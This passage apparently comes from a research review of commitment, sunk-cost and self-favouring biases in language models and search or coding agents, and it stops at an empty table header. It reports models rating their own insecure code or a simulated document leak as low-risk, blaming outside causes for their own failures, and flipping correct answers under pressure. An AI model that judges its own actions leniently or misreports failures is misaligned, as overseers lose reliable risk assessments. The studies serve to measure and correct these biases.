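On this task, gpt-oss-120B doesn't ordinarily conform at all when the prompt leaves out the experiment's name, but it conforms far more than people do when the prompt includes it. Testing only the named versions would therefore give a misleading picture of how the model ordinarily behaves. A plausible explanation is that the model's training data described the experiment, and the model reproduces the behaviour it is famous for. The name could also act as an instruction, by suggesting that the user wants the model to conform. Bose can't separate these explanations and proposes giving the model the wrong name to see whether its behaviour follows the name or the task.

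The effect of naming the experiment also varies between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, two of Meta's models, followed the group in less than 1% of answers in every version without a personality. With the agreeable personality and the experiment named, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2% of answers on the textbook task but 3.8% on an invented task that replaced the lines with strings of symbols. This suggests that it was partly reproducing what it knew about the line task.

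Naming the experiment had no effect on sunk cost, which is more informative than the zeros in the unnamed versions. The conformity question also had an obviously correct answer and a rate of zero when unnamed, but naming the experiment raised the rate to 83.3%. An obvious answer therefore doesn't prevent gpt-oss-120B from reproducing a famous result. Sunk cost may differ because textbooks teach it as a mistake to avoid, but this explanation is incomplete, since they often present framing as a mistake too and the model readily showed the framing effect.

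The finding also matters for other experiments on escalation. Saeedi and colleagues told their models to answer as "a human participating in a social experiment", which invites a model to portray a typical participant. Llama 3.1's remark about its 500 dollars may be partly such a portrayal. Barkett and colleagues' investor prompts kept Staw's division names and dates but did not tell the model that it was in an experiment. Bose did not test whether details like these are enough to make a model play a part when nobody names the study.

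### How much depends on the wording

Bose also describes Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests eight models for eleven biases, including the sunk-cost effect. It uses pairs of prompts with and without the feature that should cause the bias. By Bose's account, the sunk-cost effect was weak to negligible in all eight models. This makes it less likely that the zeros for gpt-oss-120B are peculiar to that model, although the questions in this battery may also have overly obvious answers.

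According to Bose, Pagliaro also distinguishes two sources of uncertainty, chance variation between repeated answers to the same prompt and the researcher's choice of phrasing. Phrasing mattered more for most of the eleven biases. Many effects looked significant when the analysis compared individual answers but failed a stricter test that compared one phrasing with another.

A simple formula shows why more answers do not solve this. If a researcher writes V versions of a question and collects n answers to each, the uncertainty in the average is roughly

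√(W²/V + T²/(V × n)),

where W is the typical change from one wording to another and T is the typical variation between answers to the same wording. Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. Suppose that rewording typically shifts a result by 5 percentage points and that the model is evenly split between continuing and stopping. With 160 answers to a single wording, the uncertainty is about 6.4 points. Raising the number of answers to 16,000 reduces it only to about 5 points, but spreading the original 160 over ten wordings reduces it to about 4.3.

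Malberg and colleagues asked about 1,000 different situations for each bias, so the wording of any one scenario is unlikely to explain their results, although all 1,000 share a template. Bose isolated past spending much more precisely, but used only one fixed scenario each for the textbook and invented versions. The 160 answers in each condition are therefore weak evidence of how gpt-oss-120B would respond to a different project.

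Malberg and colleagues' escalation test varies who made the decision but not whether money has already been spent, and Bose's varies the spending but not who was responsible for it. A combined test would need four versions of each question, in which either the model or a predecessor chose the project, and money either has or has not been spent on it. A model that honours other people's sunk costs, as the people in Olivola's experiments did, would continue more often after past spending, whoever chose the project. A model trying to justify its own decision would show this effect mainly when it had chosen the project itself.

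## Search agents that begin with a record of failed work

A research agent decides at every step whether to continue with its current approach or try another, whereas a model given a battery question that mentions past spending answers only once. To study these decisions, Xiao and Yu gave search agents a fabricated record of failed work and counted how often the agents then found the right route.

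### A question with a true route and a dead end

The experiment uses 200 fictional worlds, each with its own question and 19 to 29 documents. A program generated the names, dates and organisations, so a model can't answer from memory. Most documents are about 17 or 18 words long, and the agent needs four of them to reach the answer.

Each search returns the titles and snippets of up to three documents. Searching and opening a document each count as one call, and the agent must answer after 12 calls. An agent that made one search and opened one document at each of the four stages would use eight calls, leaving four to recover from mistakes.

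One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. On the correct route, a document about the event shows that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation. A document about the delegation identifies its leader, Dagny Hollman, as the curator. According to her biography, she left the observatory in 1951 and set up an organisation in Harrowgate, and a founding record identifies it as Cobalt Laboratories. The dead end starts with the organising committee and leads to Ilsa Kalvane, then to Meridian Analytics, which has nothing to do with the curator.

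The prefilled history has 0, 2, 5 or 10 steps along the dead end. In this world, the first steps are searches for the committee and for Kalvane's biography. A message then asks the agent to continue "from where you left off" and answer. Every agent still has all 12 calls and the same documents to search, so one with ten failed searches in its history has the same chance of finding Cobalt Laboratories as one starting fresh.

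Xiao and Yu count a strategy switch when at least one of the agent's own searches returns a page where more than half of the documents (at least two out of three, for example) belong to the productive line of investigation. The program labelled every document when it built the world, so nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning. For an agent with no history, a "switch" means finding the productive line.

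### How much is due to length

The neutral record separates the effect of the dead end from the effect of a long context. In the Norwick world it contains searches for people and companies such as Ilsa Ostrik and Foxglove Works, which appear on neither route. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the switching rates with no history, the neutral record and the dead end, then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D).

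The first bracket is the effect of having a long record at all, which Xiao and Yu call generic load. The second is the effect of the dead-end content.

Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral record and 23.5% with the dead-end record. Generic load therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and dead-end content accounts for the other 63.5. The 13 points may not be due to length alone, because the neutral record also contains ten irrelevant searches that the model could imitate.

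Dead-end content affected switching in eight of the nine models tested. The exception, MiniMax M2.5, switched in every world even after the dead end. Seven of the eight, all but Qwen3-Next, had switched in every world both with no history and with the neutral record. The dead end lowered their switching rates by between 3.6 points (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) and 17.4 points (Z.AI's GLM-5), with a drop of 15.0 points for Anthropic's Opus 5. A tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was left out of this comparison because its safety filter blocks fabricated tool histories.

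For Opus 5, 15 points means that it failed to switch in 30 of 200 worlds, while Luna failed in only 7 of 197. The measure may understate how much the dead end slowed these agents down, because an agent that wasted eight calls on the committee before finding Hollman would still count as having switched. The number of calls before the first productive search would be a more sensitive measure.

### Calling the work someone else's

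If agents persist to justify their own work, they should leave a dead end more readily when the work belongs to someone else. Xiao and Yu detected no such difference in switching for any of the ten models in the provenance test, which presents the failed steps as a written summary. For eight models, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next, one of the other two, switched 8 points less often when the notes came from a previous assistant. This is the opposite of what self-justification would produce, but it could be chance (p = 0.056 before correction for multiple tests).

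This is weaker evidence against self-justification than it seems, because several models probably switched nearly every time under both descriptions. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated difference is 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.9. These models have the same interval in the comparison of no history with the neutral record, where both rates were 100%. With 200 worlds, this interval results when an agent switches in all or nearly all of them under both conditions. If these models did so here, they had no reluctance to switch that ownership could have increased.

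The form of the record also seems to matter. Opus 5 failed to switch in 15% of worlds after ten fabricated tool calls, but hardly ever failed to switch after a summary of the same steps. The summary is shorter and lists one document per step instead of three, so form isn't the only difference. Still, putting the dead end into notes seems to have removed an effect that relabelling the notes did not change.

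The provenance test may also miss a kind of ownership. In the transcript, the failed searches appear as the model's own output, whereas in the summary only a sentence in the user's message attributes them to the model. Researchers could test this by showing the model the complete transcript as another agent's log.

### Failed searches the agent made itself

Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version without any fabricated work. The search tool steered the agent's first five searches towards the dead end and then returned to normal. They counted a switch only from the sixth search onwards. Here are the results beside the effects of the fabricated record:

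| | Effect of fabricated dead end (points) | Made a sixth search (%) | Switched, among those that did (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 38.8 | 48.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 21.5 | 79.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 62.5 | 77.6 |
| Opus 5 | 15.0 | 99.5 | 85.4 |
| Fable 5 | not run | 49.5 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 58.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 58.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 12.5 | 96.0 |
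| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 24.4 | 79.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 99.4 |

Many agents never reached a sixth search, because they either answered first or spent their remaining calls opening documents. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 25 of 200 trials, but switched in 24 of those. In the main experiment, an agent that read the fabricated record and answered immediately also counted as failing to switch, although it had given up searching rather than persisted. If Qwen3-Next often did this, much of its 63.5-point effect would reflect stopping too early. The switching rates alone can't distinguish this from persistence.

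Opus 5 almost always kept searching, and it switched about as often after its own failed searches as after the fabricated ones, so the fabricated record may have been a reasonable substitute for real work with this model. But an agent that has made five searches has at most seven calls left, and there was no comparison group whose first five searches had neutral results. Haiku 4.5's rate of 48.7% could therefore reflect persistence, a shortage of calls or both.

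Results from other tasks also call for caution about fabricated records, because details that an experimenter happens to write into a history can change what an agent does next. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared agents that had done an earlier task themselves with agents that received a hand-written history of it, in cases where the experience had since gone out of date. When the written history included a step that checked the saved result, agents copied the step in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves checked in 30% of runs and succeeded in 46%.

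### Whether this is a sunk-cost effect

The dead-end experiment equalises the remaining budget and the documents, as a sunk-cost test should. But it sets no price for a search, and the agent spent no effort on the fabricated steps. It also lacks the clear bad news that defines escalation of commitment. The Norwick trail ends at Meridian Analytics, which is at least an organisation, so an agent might follow it because it looks promising. In that case, the past work would make the agent overestimate its chance of success, but the agent would not be giving any weight to the effort already spent.

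The neutral record contains no lead to follow, so subtracting its effect removes the influence of length but doesn't separate attachment to past work from the influence of a misleading trail. Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments shows how strong that kind of influence can be. When they moved a document supporting a wrong answer to the top of an otherwise identical results page, nine of the ten models gave that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. However, general susceptibility to misleading documents doesn't explain which models stay on the trail. MiniMax M2.5 was the most affected by document order but unaffected by the dead end, while GLM-5 was the least affected by order and the second most affected by the dead end.

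In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the penalty for quitting grows with everything spent so far, so agents should switch less often as the number of fabricated steps increases. Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already fallen steeply after two steps, while the other models showed smaller declines or none across the range. A strong sunk-cost bias could produce an early drop, but so could one persuasive lead.

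Another rival explanation is pattern continuation. Language models can infer a task from a few examples in their context and produce more of the same, and an agent may treat its own earlier actions as such examples. It could then persist with an approach even if its past effort gave it no reason to. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents in the same situation imitated their earlier responses more when their context included more of them. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found a similar dependence in conversations, and its strength did not detectably vary with whether the earlier reasoning was good or bad.

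*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar effect after planting wrong answers in models' histories. The higher the proportion of wrong answers, the more mistakes the models made. Larger models were no less prone to this, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models when they could think before answering. The version of Qwen3-Next in Xiao and Yu's experiment has no thinking mode, which might help explain why they found such a large effect. Running a thinking version on the same worlds would test this explanation.

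The most plausible explanation for the seven smaller effects is that these agents sometimes continue a line of search that looks relevant when it appears as a series of their own tool calls. This explanation doesn't require them to weigh sunk costs, and it is compatible with the question batteries, where Bose found no effect from a sentence about money already spent. Copying the record's form can't alone explain the effects, because the same models switched in every world after a neutral record that contained an equally long pattern. A misleading lead alone doesn't fit well either, because Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apparently resisted the same lead when they read it in a summary.

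A direct test of sunk costs would keep the trail the same and vary the money or work already spent on it. The record could state that each past search cost either one cent or ten dollars, while the price of future searches stayed the same. Alternatively, one group of agents could learn about the entire dead end from a single search and another group from ten. Agents influenced by sunk costs would be slower to leave the trail when more money or work had gone into it.

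### When working agents give up

Studies of agents on longer tasks often report that the agents persist too long. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that most failed runs by command-line coding agents continued long after success had become impossible, often with the agent trying to fix the wrong problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that research agents committed too quickly to unpromising approaches. These observations don't show that past work caused the persistence, because they include no comparison with similar agents that had no past work.

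Persistence can also be the right choice. According to *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), automatically restarting coding agents at step 10 would lower their expected success by 7 percentage points, because some of the discarded runs would have succeeded. A useful test must therefore establish what the agent knew when it continued.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answered questions from a small collection of paragraphs. The agents had a budget of eight actions, and in some trials the search tool failed and returned only irrelevant text. The researchers asked the model to judge each result on a separate copy of the conversation, so that being asked couldn't affect its later behaviour. All seven agents whose judgements they recorded called the failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after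 five useless results in a row, five of the seven chose to answer on at most 7% of questions, and otherwise usually searched until their budget ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one, although it got 114 right when the program forced it to answer.

Their matched control compares agents at the same step. One group has judged every result so far useless, while the other has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The measure is

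Δ = P(answer | all useless) − P(answer | latest useless, an earlier one useful).

Both groups have spent the same number of steps, so Δ measures only the response to evidence of failure. An agent that gives up as this evidence accumulates should have a positive Δ. The four ordinary open models had values from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value can be sensible, because an agent with useful evidence has more reason to answer. But a separate analysis that allowed for this found that each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02 for the three smaller models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unprompted model whose stopping partly followed the evidence.

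The search agents recognised the bad news but rarely acted on it, whereas o4-mini, as an investor, moved most of the money after one set of bad results. The basic prompt gave the search agents little reason to hurry, since it mentioned neither the budget nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Telling the smaller models about both made them answer, but mostly on their last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and succeeded no more often. They were responding to the deadline, and there was no sign that failed searches had made them more committed.

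Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a working backup search tool, which makes the choice closer to switching strategies. Two Qwen3 models switched tools after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action. None of the agents became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated.

Coding agents can similarly fail to act on the evidence they collect. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles to solvable repair tasks, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to edit. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence to establish this, usually after seven or eight steps, but 33.5% still used all 80 steps. Among runs with no obstacle or a temporary one, 98.5% finished within the budget, so the limit was usually long enough for the work.

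The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7% when agents were given a tool for requesting human help and told that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable. The change had almost no effect on one model, which rarely used the tool. For the others, much of the persistence seems to have come from the lack of an acceptable way to stop, since a strong attachment to earlier effort would be harder to remove with one extra option.

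Training can also make agents more persistent in general. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on example runs of different lengths. On one task, a model trained on examples limited to 8K in length succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while a model trained with a 16K limit succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23 rounds. Eight attempts are too few to establish the difference on that task, but training on longer examples also made successful runs longer overall. The extra persistence helped on tasks that required recovering from errors.

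Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of past failure more directly in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* They took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini to fix real Python bugs, reset the files, and let the model try again, either from the original prompt or with a transcript of the failed attempt. The model succeeded in 29.8% of plain retries and 39.2% of retries with the transcript. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that the transcript kept the model stuck on its failed approach.

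In a follow-up, Ye and colleagues compared the transcript with a notice that the attempt had failed. Success was 12.2 points higher with the transcript than with the notice alone. Unlike Xiao and Yu's dead-end record, this transcript came with an explicit statement of failure and a fresh start, which may be why it did no harm. But the test measured success, not whether the model changed its approach. Nearly every retry that made an edit changed a file that needed fixing, so the model had few wrong locations to abandon.

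*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on games in which a legal move can make the puzzle unsolvable without warning. In one game, the human player typically made five moves on a lost board before undoing or restarting. Agents at a dead end mostly mistook rejected moves for missed clicks. When the researchers told them that the board was lost, they restarted, but most then reached another dead end, with or without a record of the failed attempt. Since agents without the record made the same mistake, attachment to earlier work is an unlikely cause. The agents seem to have judged moves by visible progress and overlooked how those moves limited their later options.

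## Judging one's own answer against another model's

A search agent's history mixes misleading leads, repeated patterns and past effort, so it is hard to tell which of them keeps the agent pursuing a failing approach. A question with two possible answers removes most of these complications. The model answers with one letter, and researchers can test whether seeing that letter again makes the model less willing to change its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to measure choice-supportive bias, and also tested whether the bias disappears when the first answer is attributed to another model.

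### Showing or hiding the first answer

Each question asked for the latitude of a city, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's is 16.8 or 25.3. The main model, a small open model from Google called Gemma 3 12B, got about three quarters of such questions right. After it answered, a second prompt repeated the question and asked for a final answer. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

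The second prompt also described advice from another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as well, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. The experiment had 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown, averaged across opposing advice, agreeing advice and no advice. After opposing advice, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of shown ones. After agreeing advice, it almost never changed its answer. These figures imply that, with no advice, it changed about 12.5% of hidden answers and none of the shown ones.

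"Changing its mind" is a loose description when the first answer is hidden. The model can't see what it said before, so it answers again, and some answers differ because the researchers sampled them with some randomness. That randomness can't explain the effect on confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues measured from the probabilities the model gave to "a" and "b", rescaled to match how often it was right. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer had come from those same probabilities, so seeing it gave the model no new information about the city.

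Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. In one, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the prompt sometimes displayed the wrong number as its first answer. The model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong in this way, compared with 8.8% when the prompt displayed its real answer. This rules out blind copying, but a model might still rely on a visible answer when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes. The other experiment tested whether the model relies more on text in the prompt than on facts it has to recall. It used invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer more often when that answer was hidden (33.2%) than when it was shown (17.2%).

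### How far advice should move a model

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with that of an ideal observer using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the model has confidence c in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy q picks the other option, the revised confidence should be

c × (1 − q) / [c × (1 − q) + (1 − c) × q].

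Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, the adviser is right 70% of the time, and the two disagree. The model's confidence should fall by 17 points, to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 63%. It should keep its answer, because it was more likely to be right than the adviser. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to about 90%.

With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, compared with 1.10 times after agreeing advice. In the example, opposing advice would lower confidence by about 43 points instead of 17, to 0.37, and the model would switch answers. With the first answer shown, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0 after adjusting for the boost from seeing the answer. Confidence in the example would then fall by 34 points because of the advice and rise by about 21 because of the boost,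 ending near 0.67. The model would keep its answer at nearly the right confidence, but only because the boost roughly offset its large overreaction to the advice.

The ratio of 2.58 is fragile because it averages over individual trials. A model that is 99% sure should lose only half a point of confidence when a 60% accurate adviser disagrees, so a loss of five points is a tenfold overreaction. The confidence levels at which Gemma switched are more informative. An ideal observer switches only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. With the first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 77% for a 50% accurate adviser, 92% for a 60% accurate one and 96% for a 70% accurate one. It therefore often gave up an answer it was 70% sure of on advice no better than chance.

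The benchmark also assumes that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently, although the prompt describes them as trained on the same data. If they tend to fail on the same questions, the adviser's answer should change the model's confidence less. In the example, independence implies that both are right together 56% of the time. If that figure were 65%, disagreement should lower confidence only from 0.80 to 0.75, and agreement should raise it by about one percentage point instead of ten. The overreaction to opposing advice would then be larger than reported, and the model would be overreacting to agreement too.

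### Stubborn until contradicted

Kumaran and colleagues ran the main experiment on four other models and found the same two tendencies in three of them, though they could not measure confidence in o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The ratios below are for hidden first answers, and a value of 1 means an ideal response:

| | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden (%) | Changed after opposing advice, answer shown (%) | Reaction to opposing advice | Reaction to agreeing advice |
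|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 39.2 | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 | 39.2 | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 83.8 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 36.2 | not measured | not measured |

The contrast is clearest in GPT-4o. Without advice, it changed 0.7% of its answers when its first answer was shown and 35.2% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of the answers it was shown, nearly as many as when they were hidden. Testing GPT-4o only without advice would therefore overstate how firmly it keeps to an answer it has been shown.

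The fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after opposition (33.7%). It evidently couldn't use the advice, so its results provide little evidence about either tendency. Much newer models have replaced all five, although Kumaran and colleagues reported the same two tendencies again in the peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

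Giving way to a peer also seems to be the more common error in debates between models. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared how much weight models give to their own answers and to a peer's. The models uncritically agreed with the peer far more often than they stubbornly favored their own view. Choi, Zhu and Li propose removing the labels that show which answer is whose, so that a model has to give both the same weight.

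Somewhat newer models still give up correct answers easily. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told seven models to write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice exam questions. In a new session, each model answered the question normally and, if it was right, read the argument it had written for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its correct answers, and across the seven models the rates ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may differ when the models can think before replying.

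### Whose answer it was

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's tendency to keep a first answer depended on authorship by telling it that the answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma's final answer differed from the first in 31.3% of cases when the first was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, a difference that was not significant. Seeing the first answer made Gemma more likely to keep it only when that answer was presented as its own.

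They take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency, but the new prompt changed more than the answer's author. It also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown and asked Gemma whether to change that model's answer instead of its own. Gemma may have ignored the answer because the prompt gave it no reason to trust the source. Ignoring it completely would still be a mistake if a similar model is right about three quarters of the time. A fairer comparison would state the same accuracy for both sources.

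Nikeghbal and colleagues found that attributing an opposing argument to the model can also make it more likely to abandon its own answer. In one version of their test, the prompt added that the model had written the opposing argument in an earlier session. All seven models then abandoned correct answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 7.0 for GPT-5.1 and 0.9 for Gemma 4 26B.

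A better explanation for this result is that models treat their own earlier output as evidence, which would make them more likely to keep a displayed answer and also more likely to be persuaded by an opposing argument credited to them. A need to defend the current answer would not produce this result. However, the added sentence also implies that the model once reached a different answer by reasoning, which is itself a reason to doubt the current one. No version credited the argument to another author, so the increase might come partly from naming any source at all.

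### Rating an action the model has just taken

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own work too kindly when it is more than a one-letter answer, including code and actions taken with software tools. The researchers used Claude models from Anthropic, Gemma and Gemini models from Google, and OpenAI models up to GPT-5. They count ten models but name eleven.

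Khullar and colleagues compared a model's ratings of the same work in three formats. In the baseline, the work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, and the model rated its correctness or risk from 0 to 10. In the "previous turn" format, the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. They call it self-attribution bias when the work gets a better rating in either of the last two formats than in the baseline.

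One task was to write fixes for real software bugs, and the researchers tested which ones worked. They measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's ratings of its own code scored 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Most of the drop came from broken fixes, which GPT-5 rated too highly when they appeared as its own. Ratings of working fixes rose less, perhaps because they were already near the top of the scale.

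Another task planted comments in the code that encouraged models to write insecure fixes. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a fix when it appeared as their own work. In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. The researchers left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful computer action, which could affect the size of the bias in those tasks.

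The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code as if it were its own, it scored 0.99 in both formats, so the format alone doesn't make every model a worse judge. Three of ten models rated essays they had not written as less harmful, on average, when the essays appeared as their own, while the other seven rated them as more harmful. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias in its ratings of insecure code.

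Simply telling the model who wrote the work had little effect. Khullar and colleagues always put insecure code in the user's message, and either said the model wrote it, said another model wrote it, or named no author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own part of the conversation, especially when the model had written it.

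### Speaking well of what one chose

Choice-supportive bias also affects how people remember and describe the options. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), Zhuang, Cao and colleagues adapted a memory experiment for 17 models. Each model chose between pairs of options described by features such as "very comfortable seats", then said which option each feature belonged to. The descriptions were still in the conversation, so a careful reader would make no mistakes. Most models were more accurate about the good features of options they had chosen than about those of options they had rejected.

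A follow-up, *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports the size of the bias in four models. The gap in accuracy was 32 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 12 for GPT-4o, 7 for Qwen3-235B and 6 for DeepSeek-R1. Further training on 2,500 examples, including some that described the same feature as belonging to a chosen and a rejected option, cut the gap to 3 points or less in the last three models. In GPT-4o-mini, the gap reversed direction and shrank to 7 points. The bias therefore seems correctable in these models. Some OpenAI models in the original experiment also assigned bad features to the option they had chosen, which looks more like attention to that option than defense of it.

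In Zhuang and colleagues' second experiment, models chose between two job candidates who had equal numbers of good, bad and neutral traits, and then interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 to 5. All 19 models described the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively on average, while most described the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The bias grew when small wording changes, such as adding "to you", implied that the model had more control over the decision. Some models showed less bias than the 284 university-educated people who did the same task.

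As in the investment task, choosers differ from non-choosers because they picked the option they preferred. A model that rates one candidate higher may interpret an ambiguous trait in that candidate's favour even if it isn't defending its choice. It may also treat a request to interpret a rejected candidate's traits as a request for reasons to reject them. Assigning the choice at random and telling the model that the choice was its own would help separate these causes.

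### Who gets the blame

Ownership can affect how a model explains a failure as well as how it rates an answer. People often blame circumstances for their own mistakes and character or ability for other people's, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested models for it with 200 invented records of failed work. In half, an agent worked for a human, and in the other half, one agent carried out another's plan. GPT-5.1 wrote the records so that either the agent or something outside its control could be at fault.

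Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own failure and once as an outside auditor. Each time, it had to blame either the agent or external causes. When two agents worked together, GPT-5.1 blamed external causes in 55% of cases as the agent and 35% as the auditor. Across the six models, the gap between the two roles ranged from 13 to 26 percentage points. When the agent worked for a human, GPT-5.1 blamed external causes in 5% of cases as the agent and 1% as the auditor.

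These models had not done the failed work, and only their instructions changed. An auditor is supposed to look for faults in the agent, so part of the gap may come from models following their instructions rather than protecting themselves. The result could still matter for escalation, because an agent that blames a failure on a slow server has a reason to try the same plan again. But Li and colleagues measured only blame, not whether the agent would persist.

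### Commitment without a sunk cost

None of these experiments tests the sunk-cost effect. Gemma invested almost nothing in its first answer, and keeping or changing it took the same effort. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an agent that has invested nothing faces no penalty for quitting, however strong its bias. A preference for the shown answer must therefore come from something else, such as self-consistency or treating the answer as evidence. The latitude test doesn't test escalation either, since nothing has failed and no further investment is possible. The closest thing to bad news in that test is opposing advice, and the models reacted to it too strongly.

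This distinction partly resolves the apparent conflict with the experiments that found no effect of ownership. Xiao and Yu's search agents could tell whose notes they had only from a sentence in the prompt, and Khullar and colleagues found that such a sentence also has little effect on ratings. A rating from 0 to 10 or a shift in confidence can also reveal a bias too weak to change a decision, such as whether to leave a dead end.

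In the latitude test, calling the answer another model's did remove Gemma's tendency to stick with it. The published prompt changes only the user's message, so the answer apparently stayed in the model's own part of the conversation. It may be easier to get a model to treat text that looks like its own output as another model's than to get it to treat other text as its own. The result could also be due to the prompt's statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Researchers could separate these possibilities by independently varying who actually produced the work, where it appears in the conversation, and whom the prompt names as its author.

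The other important difference is evidence. In the investment task, o4-mini had five years of results to consider, and it gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had inherited. Gemma's attachment to its own answer was complete when it had nothing new to consider, and GPT-4o's almost disappeared when an adviser contradicted it. Clear financial results could also outweigh a model's attachment to its earlier investment, but they would not explain why o4-mini gave slightly less to the division it had chosen.

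## Advisers told what their principal already believes

In the latitude test, models overreacted to an invented adviser that contradicted them. A model that works for someone also has to deal with its principal's opinions, which the principal may already have acted on. An adviser could side with its principal for three reasons, all of which can produce the same advice. Deference means agreeing because the view is the principal's, regardless of the evidence. Reasonable trust means treating the view as evidence, because the principal may know something the adviser doesn't. Escalation on the principal's behalf means recommending more investment in a failing course because of what the principal has already put into it.

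### A mistaken belief and a request to check it

Xiao and Yu tested how search agents respond when a user suggests a wrong answer. They used the same kind of search tool as in their dead-end experiment, with 200 new fictional worlds and a limit of eight calls. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In the main condition the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

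The correct answer was Dagny Vantiel. Three firsthand records from the time supported her, and three later records credited Corvane. An agent that read both sets had good reason to prefer Vantiel, and the user had explicitly invited a correction.

The table compares each agent's results with no stated belief (first figure) and with the wrong belief (second figure). "Contrary evidence" means documents that support the correct answer.

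| | Accuracy lost (points) | Found contrary evidence (%) | Opened it (%) | Gave the wrong answer after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
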